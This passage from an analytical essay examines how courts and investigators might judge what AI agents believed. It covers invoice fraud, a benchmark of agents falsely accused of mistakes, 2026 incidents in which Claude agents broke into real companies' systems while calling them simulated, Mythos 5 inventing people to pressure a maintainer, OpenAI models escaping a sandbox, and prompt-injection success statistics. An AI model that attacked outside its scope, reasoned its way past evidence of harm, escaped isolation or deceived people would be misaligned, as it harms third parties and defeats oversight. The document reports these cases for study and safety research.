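Cerruti and colleagues came close to such a test when they corrected the false permissions in agents' notes. The executors then behaved differently, so they had accepted what was written in the notes.

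Variant B is harder because the mismatch in the log was already some evidence against the proposition, and the agent still paid. Its behaviour fits two explanations. The agent may have treated the mismatch as a clerical difference, such as an abbreviated company name, and would have stopped if the evidence had been clearer. Or perhaps it would have paid no matter what it read, because nothing in its instructions connected names with payments.

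Running the agent again might not settle the question either. Language models often respond differently to the same input, and the definition has no threshold for deciding whether an agent that refuses to pay in 60 runs out of 100 holds the belief. An agent that works from text also can't observe who owns an account. It can only read another document, which it may also have reason to doubt.

An agent's own account of what it believed may be unreliable. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine developers training an AI to answer questions about the weather, who can check its answers about temperature against their instruments but have no measurement of sunshine. An honest system would give its best guess about the sunshine, but another might learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept.

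If the evaluators are always right, the two systems can give the same answers, so feedback on those answers cannot distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. If the invoice agent later says that the notice looked genuine, it may therefore be saying so because reviewers tend to accept that explanation. The theorem doesn't show that agents usually misreport their beliefs, and it leaves open methods that examine a model's internal workings.

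### Judging the people instead

Some legal scholars would avoid asking what the machine believed. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI programs have no intentions, and that this should not protect their users from liability. They recommend two techniques courts already use. A court can ascribe intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court can also apply an objective standard, asking whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care. They also argue that a firm should not get a lower duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

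Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot knew the list was false. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist, and ask whether its designers were negligent. A court could treat variant B the same way, by asking whether careful designers would have let an agent pay after it recorded a mismatch. The court would need to know what information the agent had, but not what the agent believed.

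Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes uses a subjective standard, which depends on what a person actually knew. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. The rule exists because people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet about things worth saying. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give software the benefit of a subjective standard, because it has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits.

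But the defendant will be a person or a company, and people do have liberty to protect. Where an offence requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether those behind the AI acted reasonably. A criminal court could then convict a software engineer of a serious offence for a careless design. Ayres and Balkin can point out that their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly about civil liability, where courts have long used objective standards. Their theory is therefore much more persuasive about who should pay compensation than about who is guilty.

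It also assumes there is somebody to judge. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, including corporations and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom legal authorities can find and question. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. The invoice case does not raise this problem because the manufacturer and the software firm are both easy to find.

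Mukherjee and Chang examine the AI system as a source of evidence about people. In their theory of "operational agency", a system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict stands in for foresight, and its safety design stands in for a standard of care. They graph how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use the graph to divide culpability among developers, deployers and users.

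They take some encouragement from Roman law. A slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund that his master had set aside. The master was liable for those dealings up to the value of the fund, or in full if he had ordered the transaction himself. The manufacturer's £50,000 limit works somewhat like that fund, although it caps each payment rather than the manufacturer's liability.

In variant B, the name check is evidence that the system could detect a warning sign, and the payment is evidence that nothing in its safety design made it stop. But the system's ability to detect the sign does not show that its makers foresaw this fraud, which they may never have imagined. The theory could also penalize good engineering, since an agent that records mismatches creates evidence against its makers that would not exist if it never checked. Mukherjee and Chang have a partial answer, because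 safety design can count for or against a defendant, and it would count against a firm whose agent checks nothing. A team that built a name check also presumably knew why names matter, so it is fair to ask why a failed check did not stop the payment. That supports a finding of negligence better than a finding that anyone knew about the fraud.

### Intention without a legal person

In *The Phantom Agent* (May 2026), Gervais and Nay propose letting courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the agent a legal person. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Companies have no minds either,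 yet courts convict them of crimes. Gervais and Nay treat intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and they argue that a court can attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people or firms it acts for.

They accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial", the view that systems without minds cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always be traced to a human. The charge seems overstated, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to programs. Both pairs of scholars want humans to answer for what agents do.

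But contract cases are a weak guide to criminal guilt. Contract law protects the buyer who relied on the signature, so a court can ignore what the seller privately thought. A jury that infers from the evidence that a woman knew the umbrella was someone else's is making a claim about her mind, and if it is wrong, it has convicted an innocent person. Convictions of companies usually depend on what human employees did and knew. Gervais and Nay can answer that they do not propose to convict the agent, and that criminal charges would mainly be for people who deployed one recklessly or put others in danger.

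When an agent is tricked into paying a thief, a court that attributes the agent's intention to make the payment to the manufacturer should also attribute the agent's mistake about who would receive it. Otherwise the manufacturer would seem to have intended to pay the thief.

In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) go furthest towards saying that a machine can be guilty. They argue that, at a suitable level of abstraction, both humans and AI systems can have the beliefs, awareness and intentions that matter to *mens rea*. They imagine two medical robots that each give a patient a fatal drug. The first follows the standard protocol and does not know about the patient's allergy. The second knows that the drug will kill the patient and gives it anyway, perhaps to avoid the cost of an expensive treatment.

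Lagioia and Sartor regard these as different malfunctions that need different repairs. The first robot needs better information or a narrower job, while the second must be kept from adopting such a plan. The distinction is useful even to someone who thinks neither robot has a mind. In the invoice case, the agent in variant A needed better evidence, whereas the agent in variant B needed to respond to evidence it already had.

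They also suggest that a human might escape sanctions by invoking a justification or excuse for the machine's act, as when a driverless car damages property to save its passenger. A user could then argue that the forgery excuses the agent and therefore the user. That argument would not cover the user's own choices, such as switching off the approval setting in variant C.

Lagioia and Sartor accept that beliefs and aims are not enough for criminal responsibility. A responsible agent must also be able to recognize reasons and respond to them. One theory they cite adds that the process behind the decision must be the agent's own, and treats brain manipulation as an excuse. A system that obeys a line of hidden text in a CV seems unlikely to meet these conditions. But people can be manipulated too, and Lagioia and Sartor claim only that some AI systems may meet the conditions, if not now then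 in the near future. Whether punishing such a system would achieve anything is a separate question.

### One lie and three levels of trust

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) reports an experiment with agents whose beliefs a researcher could read directly. Five agents drew water, dug ore and hauled it in a simulated mining settlement. They were conventional programs with stored lists of propositions, not language models. A separate ledger checked every act they attempted against the true state of the settlement.

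The researchers gave all five inhabitants the same false statement about a batch of ore that had never existed. They varied how much the programs trusted the source and ran each version three times over a simulated week.

| Trust in the source | What happened to the statement | Futile acts in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Every program stored it as a belief | 961, 837 and 877 |
| No trust check | Every program stored it as a belief | 884, 992 and 897 |
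| Negative | Every program rejected it | 0, 0 and 0 |

The ledger blocked all 5,455 attempts to act on the lie. Since the statement was the same each time, the trust setting determined whether the programs believed it. The researchers had chosen that setting, and it did not depend on whether the statement was true, so a program set to distrust the source would also have rejected an accurate statement from it.

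Each refusal carried a label indicating that the attempt contradicted the state of the world, but the programs kept trying because no part of their decision process used the refusals. This makes it hard to say whether they believed the lie. Marsden and colleagues define a belief as a stored proposition that is available for choosing actions, and by that definition the programs believed it. By Ward's definition, the answer depends on what counts as observing, because the programs received hundreds of messages indicating that the ore did not exist and carried on as before.

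In an earlier trial, the programs formed a false belief about some ore without anyone lying to them, and acted on it more than 800 times in each run. So although the lie made the programs believe in the missing ore, their design kept them looking for it all week. Agents built on a language model gave up much sooner in another trial, where they competed for a resource that someone else had reserved. They met one to three refusals per run, compared with about 40 for the conventional programs. The researchers did not test these agents with the lie about the ore.

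### Agents falsely accused of a mistake

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial language models on 365 tasks. In each task, the agent either completed some work correctly or took over work that was already correct. It then received a message or found a document that wrongly blamed the work for a later problem. The files contained evidence in favour of the work, but the agent could not access the facts that would have disproved the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. The researchers measured harm by replaying later events, such as attempts to connect to a website, and counting how many failed.

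Fourteen models were tested in the coding tool Claude Code. The share of runs in which they damaged correct work ranged from 12.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2 per cent. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had no replacement and that removing the certificate would shut down secure connections, but removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

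Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then do the damage, while stronger ones more often cited the evidence for the work and damaged it anyway. Claude Opus 5 did the latter in 11.52 per cent of its runs, more than half of those in which it caused damage.

An agent that does this resembles the one in variant B, and its behavior has at least two possible explanations. It may have come to believe the accusation despite the evidence, or it may have obeyed without believing it, like an employee who carries out an order he thinks is foolish. Harm was greater when the accusation came with authority than under any other kind of pressure, which fits obedience better, though people also tend to believe their managers. Ward's test would settle which explanation is right by showing the agent that the accusation was false. Mao and colleagues deliberately made that information unavailable because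 they wanted to know how agents behave without it.

Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3 per cent of runs in Claude Code and 43.14 per cent in another coding tool, OpenCode, although it recognized the evidence about equally well in both. What an agent treats as true when it acts therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

Instructions also made a large difference. In tests on two of the models, a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work cut the rate of damage from 41.89 to 13.15 per cent. But every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that never admitted a mistake would have got a perfect score. Another language model judged whether agents had accepted blame and whether they had used the evidence. It agreed with human experts in 85.0 per cent of audited runs on the first question and 88.3 per cent on the second.

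### What a record of beliefs would have to contain

If behaviour is ambiguous and the agent's self-reports are unreliable, the remaining option is to keep a record while the agent works. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues proposed a record with five items for each belief. They use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment that a system stores, revises and acts on, and do not claim that language models believe things as people do. The table applies the five items to the belief that the new account in variant B was the supplier's.

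| Item | Possible entry in variant B |
|---|---|
| Strength | How firmly the agent treated the account as the supplier's, before and after it noticed the mismatch |
| Uncertainty | How much doubt remained at each point |
| Evidence | The emailed notice, the employee's approval and the name on the account |
| Reliability of sources | Low for an unverified email, higher for the name on the account |
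| Vulnerability to manipulation | High, because fraudsters often forge changes of bank details |

Li and colleagues also want systems to check whether sources that agree are independent. The employee in variant B approved the new details after reading the same forged notice as the agent, so his approval added little to the evidence. A record that listed the notice and the approval as separate confirmations would make the agent's belief look better supported than it was.

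In their design, a filter blocks any change of belief that has weak evidence behind it and seems to exploit a vulnerability. They tested a prototype on 1,013 deception attempts that used text and images. The share of unsafe responses fell from 67.92 to 8.19 per cent, and the filter wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. In 400 attacks through an agent's tools and memory, the success rate fell from 6.5 per cent to zero. These figures measure how well the filter stops attacks, not whether the record accurately explains why an agent acted.

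It might not, because a language model writes the entries, and a forgery good enough to fool the agent might also lead it to record the forged notice as reliable. What a system writes down also may not determine its actions, as with the agents that cited good evidence and then ignored it. Li and colleagues acknowledge other risks, including errors that build up in the extra layer and companies using such records to identify their most easily influenced users.

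An investigator would therefore need two things besides the five items. The record would need to show which beliefs the agent relied on for each action, so that the investigator could trace the payment in variant B to a particular entry about the account. The deployer would also need to keep the exact inputs, settings and model version, so that someone else could change that entry and run the agent again. Otherwise, an investigator might learn that the agent had doubts about the account, but not what would have made it stop.

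## What did the 2026 incidents with misinformed agents show?

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a chance to test the beliefs of several Claude agents that had broken into real organizations' computers. The break-ins happened during security tests that should have had no connection to the internet. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so the researchers could change a piece of evidence, restart the model from that point and see whether it still went ahead with the break-in.

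The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by the security firm Irregular. These exercises are a common way to measure hacking skill. An agent gets a fictional story and a target machine, and has to break in and find a hidden piece of data called the flag. Anthropic told the agent that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither firm knew about the error, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026.

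Anthropic and Irregular believed what the instructions said, so strictly speaking nobody lied, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* described the environment as having "lied to the model by accident". They were like the honest caller who mistakes an umbrella for a rifle and warns the shopping centre guard. There is no attacker to convict, and nobody used the agents as instruments.

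Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

### What the agents did, and who had agreed to it

| Model | Act | Authorization | Belief, as the agent stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Instructions called for an attack; the security company had agreed to nothing | The internet it had reached was simulated |
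| Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems and downloaded files, then stopped | The same instructions to attack; no consent from the company | The systems were simulated and belonged to other contestants' exercises |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's web application in four runs, and in one of them deleted a user's account | The same instructions to attack; no consent from the company | The company was real but was part of the exercise |
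| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine and read someone's personal information | The same instructions to attack; no consent from the owner | The machine was part of the exercise |

Anthropic could authorize an attack on Irregular's practice machines but not on a stranger's database, just as Amazon's customers could not give the Comet shopping agent permission on Amazon's behalf. But the instructions didn't say which systems were in scope or where the agent could look for the flag, so an agent could fairly take them as permission to attack anything inside the exercise. The agent's mistake was to believe that the database was part of the exercise.

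The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to abandon it with a command. A second configuration error prevented the command from working. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it looked for other machines. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

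### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It said the agents had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were simulations. Anthropic had some grounds for this claim, since the agents' instructions had described the systems as simulations and security exercises often include realistic details to make the test fair. In their chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself between actions, the agents also regularly called the internet a simulation.

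Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. In the July account, Anthropic said that the lengths the agent went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a harsher verdict. It identified two failings. The first was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The second was recklessness, which meant a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

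The basic facts about the break-ins had hardly changed between the two accounts. The July account had relied on what the agents wrote about their beliefs, and Anthropic now conceded that this was too little to support such strong claims. For the September account, its researchers read the transcripts more thoroughly and used three other methods:

- They paused a transcript, asked the model a question and recorded its answer.
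- They edited a transcript and ran the model from that point many times, which they called resampling.
- They used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity.

The second account is more believable partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic's models. It is still a company's investigation of itself, so Anthropic agreed to an independent inquiry by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The inquiry was initially set for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had also received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

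### Did Mythos 5 believe its own story?

Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public site where programmers download Python software. Opening an account there took most of the run, and at one point the agent looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package.

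The researchers first tested whether the model could recognize evidence that the system was real. They showed the results of each action in the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly judged only three results, or 1 per cent, that way. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not say whether the other 27 per cent came from a real system.

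Some of that gap has an innocent explanation, because the copies were answering a direct question and nobody had told them that they had no internet access. Someone who knows a fire drill is scheduled will reasonably interpret a ringing alarm differently from someone who doesn't.

An agent's trust in its instructions should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and each clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One clue reduces the odds to 99 to 2, so the agent should still think the environment is simulated. Seven independent clues multiply the odds of a real internet by 128, making them 128 to 99 in favour. An agent that forgets earlier clues and weighs each new one against the original 99 to 1 will never reach that point. Mythos 5 made a worse mistake by treating some signs of reality as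 proof of how elaborate the simulation was. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

The agent's answers also changed in a suspicious way as it worked. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to about 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published it, around action 1,400. Later, when the software replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary, the figure jumped to about 40 per cent. The agent's confidence seems to have depended on how much of its own earlier reasoning it was reading.

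Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of those cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7 per cent it stopped or scaled back its actions. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

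Resampling gives better evidence because it measures what the agent does. The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate information. With these signs, the agent wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent without them. It acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays either way. In one replay it wrote that the site looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

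The researchers then added a single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In every replay, the agent stopped trying to publish the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. By Ward's definition, this is good evidence that the agent had accepted the simulation story, since it acted differently when it learned that the story was false. Weaker evidence against the story changed what the agent wrote, but it carried on with the task.

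Momentum may be part of the explanation. In replays without a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 never stopped. With the reminder, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since.

The resampling has limits. Each replay began with the agent's earlier conduct in the transcript, so some of the misbehaviour may have been the model continuing a pattern. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses, and the agent may have noticed that they were simulated.

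The interpretability results are much weaker. One tool, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences, produced signs that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the agent had called it simulated. Another found traces of words such as "probably" in 11.6 per cent of the relevant positions in the text, against 8.2 per cent in a comparison sample. The first tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats both results as inconclusive. A court would have even more reason for caution, because a stray signal of doubt doesn't show that the agent knew the truth.

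### The research model that stopped

The internal research model did much more to find out where it was. Its target machine shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model reached the internet while searching for it. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

That was a poor reading of the results. Separate copies of the model judged 66 per cent of the evidence from this period to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31 per cent in the original run. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75 per cent of the replays that it was in a simulation. Still, the replica theory is harder to refute than a belief that the internet is switched off. A perfect copy would explain all the clues, so they would no longer count as independent evidence.

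Later, the agent saw the name of a real company on a system it had entered, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from this because the newest of the three models had shown the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see.

Replays of that moment were less reassuring, with the agent backing off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred. But if an agent that doesn't stop early tends to keep going, the attack could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

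The company's name affected whether the agent stopped. The agent never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one, but it always stopped when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the company was real. In another set of replays, the instructions included a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and the agent used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

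A fair judge would give the agent some credit for testing its surroundings, and less for stopping. An agent that saw the same name and carried on would have had the same dispositions but worse luck. It would be like the doctor in Holly Smith's example who didn't read a journal and then happened to treat a baby whom reading it would have saved.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After attacking its assigned target without success, it found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and recognized that the website was real. When the researchers paused the transcripts and asked, in 89 per cent of answers it said that the company was real, and in 75 per cent that it was authorized to enter the system.

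The agent's reasons were that the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name, but neither amounts to permission. When asked what the system was, the agent gave an average probability of 47 per cent that it belonged to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organizers, and 25 per cent that it belonged to a real company that had nothing to do with the exercise. But in replays of key moments, its reasoning, unprompted, questioned the system's ownership or its own authorization only 1.5 per cent of the time.

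The researchers then changed the evidence to see which belief mattered:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the agent acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69 per cent |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67 per cent |
| A notice on the company's system prohibiting access | 23 per cent |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0 per cent |

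Evidence about permission changed the agent's behaviour a lot, while evidence that the company was real made almost no difference because the agent already accepted that. With the notice in place, attempts to alter data, probe the system or get past its access controls fell from about 21 to 2 per cent of replays, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. So the agent's belief that it had permission did influence its conduct.

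This helps support treating authorization and belief separately. An investigator who asked only whether the agent knew the company was real would have concluded that it knowingly attacked an outsider. Asking what the agent believed it was permitted to do leads to a less damning conclusion.

When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who exactly had authorized it, and whether that authorization covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission. This result deserves less weight than the others. The question strongly hinted at the answer, and Mao and colleagues found that agents often accept blame even for work they did correctly, so such an admission is poor evidence of what an agent believed earlier.

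### Reasonable mistake, recklessness or willful blindness?

Anthropic uses "recklessness" more broadly than the law does, for any tendency to continue when harm is possible, whether or not the agent noticed the danger. The criminal law's categories still help to distinguish between the agents' mistakes.

All the agents began with a reasonable belief, because their instructions came from the people running the test, who were best placed to know whether it was connected to the internet. An agent that doubted every such statement would be of little use. The July account was right to excuse the initial belief, but wrong to excuse everything the agents did after they had seen evidence that the instructions were wrong or incomplete.

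Mythos 5 comes closest to recklessness. It wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, had evidence that it was real, and published anyway. Its best defense is that by the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, it hardly ever acknowledged a risk. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who has sincerely stopped believing in a danger is not consciously disregarding it. But Mythos 5 may still have been reckless earlier, when it chose its plan. If it argued itself out of a risk it had seen, its later ignorance resulted from what Holly Smith called a benighting act.

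Willful blindness fits less well. Mythos 5 appears to have been indifferent to whether its environment was real or simulated. It never tested this systematically, and it noted several times that its next step would work either way. Under the US Supreme Court's test, failing to investigate is not a deliberate step to avoid the truth, and an agent that puts the chance of a real target at 5 per cent has not acknowledged a high probability. The case for willful blindness would be stronger if interpretability tools had shown that the model privately recognized the truth, but they detected only faint signs of doubt.

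The research model investigated but misjudged what it found. Its mistake is closer to negligence, at least until it saw a real company's name. Opus 4.7 was wrong about a fact, since its belief would have been true if the company had agreed to take part. A person who sincerely made that mistake would have a defence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, because they would not know the access was unauthorized. The mistake was still careless, because Opus 4.7 relied on a similar name when the consequences for somebody else could be serious.

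These labels describe the agents' conduct and don't automatically apply to Anthropic's staff. No one there knew that the machines were online, so it would be hard to show that anyone consciously disregarded the risk of a break-in. Negligence, which matters more for civil liability and moral blame, is easier to argue. Anthropic itself said that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before testing began and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also thought that the agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. The false statement explains why the agents thought they were in a sealed exercise, much as the hoax call explains why armed police surrounded Andrew Finch's house, but it doesn't fully explain what the agents did after the evidence changed.

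### When the internet was open on purpose

The evaluators' false statement may not have been essential to Mythos 5's behaviour. In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately enabled internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

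In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the change. AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

The institute had also made mistakes, including a faulty prompt that in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. In August AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

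In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 statements to the summary that Mythos 5 was using to keep track of its work. The statements suggested or said that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued to attack in every sample, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

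This result is more serious than Anthropic's. In Anthropic's replays, one clear statement that a machine was real stopped the original attack every time. The warning's position may explain some of the difference. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest output the agent had read, whereas the institute's additions were part of a long summary. Anthropic's own reminders also became much less effective after a few turns.

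Mythos 5 often justified its actions by saying the maintainer was a simulated character. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. Every one they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, whereas random errors would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion.

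Six of the seven models in this experiment, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in just three models.

All of these follow-up experiments are limited by being simulations. Researchers can't ethically let an agent attack real people to find out whether it would, so an agent that calls its environment a simulation is correct. In Anthropic's recreation of a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that the environment or the people in it were fake. Some of those agents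 may have been making excuses, and others may have noticed that the messages from supposed humans read as if a machine had written them.

### Agents that broke out

In a third incident, disclosed by OpenAI on 21 July, several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment with no open connection to the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, which is how it found the Claude incidents.

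Anthropic stressed in July that its agents had reached the internet through an open path, while OpenAI's had forced their way out. That difference matters when judging how the agents left their test environments, because an agent that breaks through a barrier has a clear sign that it is going somewhere it should not. It matters less to the outside organizations, because the Claude agents also broke into systems once they were online.

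Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and told the agents that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count as a solution. None of its released models, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. In the hacking exercise, by contrast, Mythos 5 had an 82 per cent rate of severely harmful actions. The explicit rule may have helped, but the two simulations differed in other ways, and Anthropic did not test the rule separately.

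## What does a developer owe for a model that can be deceived?

Anthropic did not know that its test machines were online, so it could say that it did not expect the break-ins. A developer can hardly say the same when planted text misleads one of its agents, because developers test for this and publish the results. Those results matter most in civil claims, where liability often depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

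### How often planted text works

In July 2026 Anthropic published Claude Opus 5's results on a test with 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, in which agents wrote code, used tools or operated a screen. TechFeed reports that Anthropic built the test with the security firm Gray Swan and a British and an American government institute, because Claude models had almost stopped failing the previous test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a separate result for agents that browse the web. The table also includes figures for an older Claude model from VentureBeat, and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

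| Model | Test conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | None in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8 per cent on a single attempt, 78.6 per cent by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1 per cent by the 200th attempt |
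| Claude Opus 4.8 | The 28-scenario test | 0.5 per cent on a single attempt, 5.5 per cent within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The 28-scenario test | 0.2 per cent on a single attempt, 2.0 per cent within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, in Anthropic's own software | None |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's test of text planted in outside material | About 2.9 per cent |

Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so the table doesn't show whose models are safer. It does show that attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying, and that some situations are much harder to exploit than others. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had the same independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries, yet about a fifth of the attacks were still failing after 200. A developer that runs such tests learns where its model is weak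 as well as how often it fails.

The results also depend on who is attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. In an open contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

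The rates have fallen quickly, but OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. On its website, OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem."

These tests mostly measure whether planted text can make an agent abandon its instructions. In the invoice case, the agent believed the forged notice and thought it was following its instructions to pay suppliers. A model with a perfect score on these tests could therefore still pay the thief, as an honest clerk could.

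### Does a known weakness count for or against the developer?

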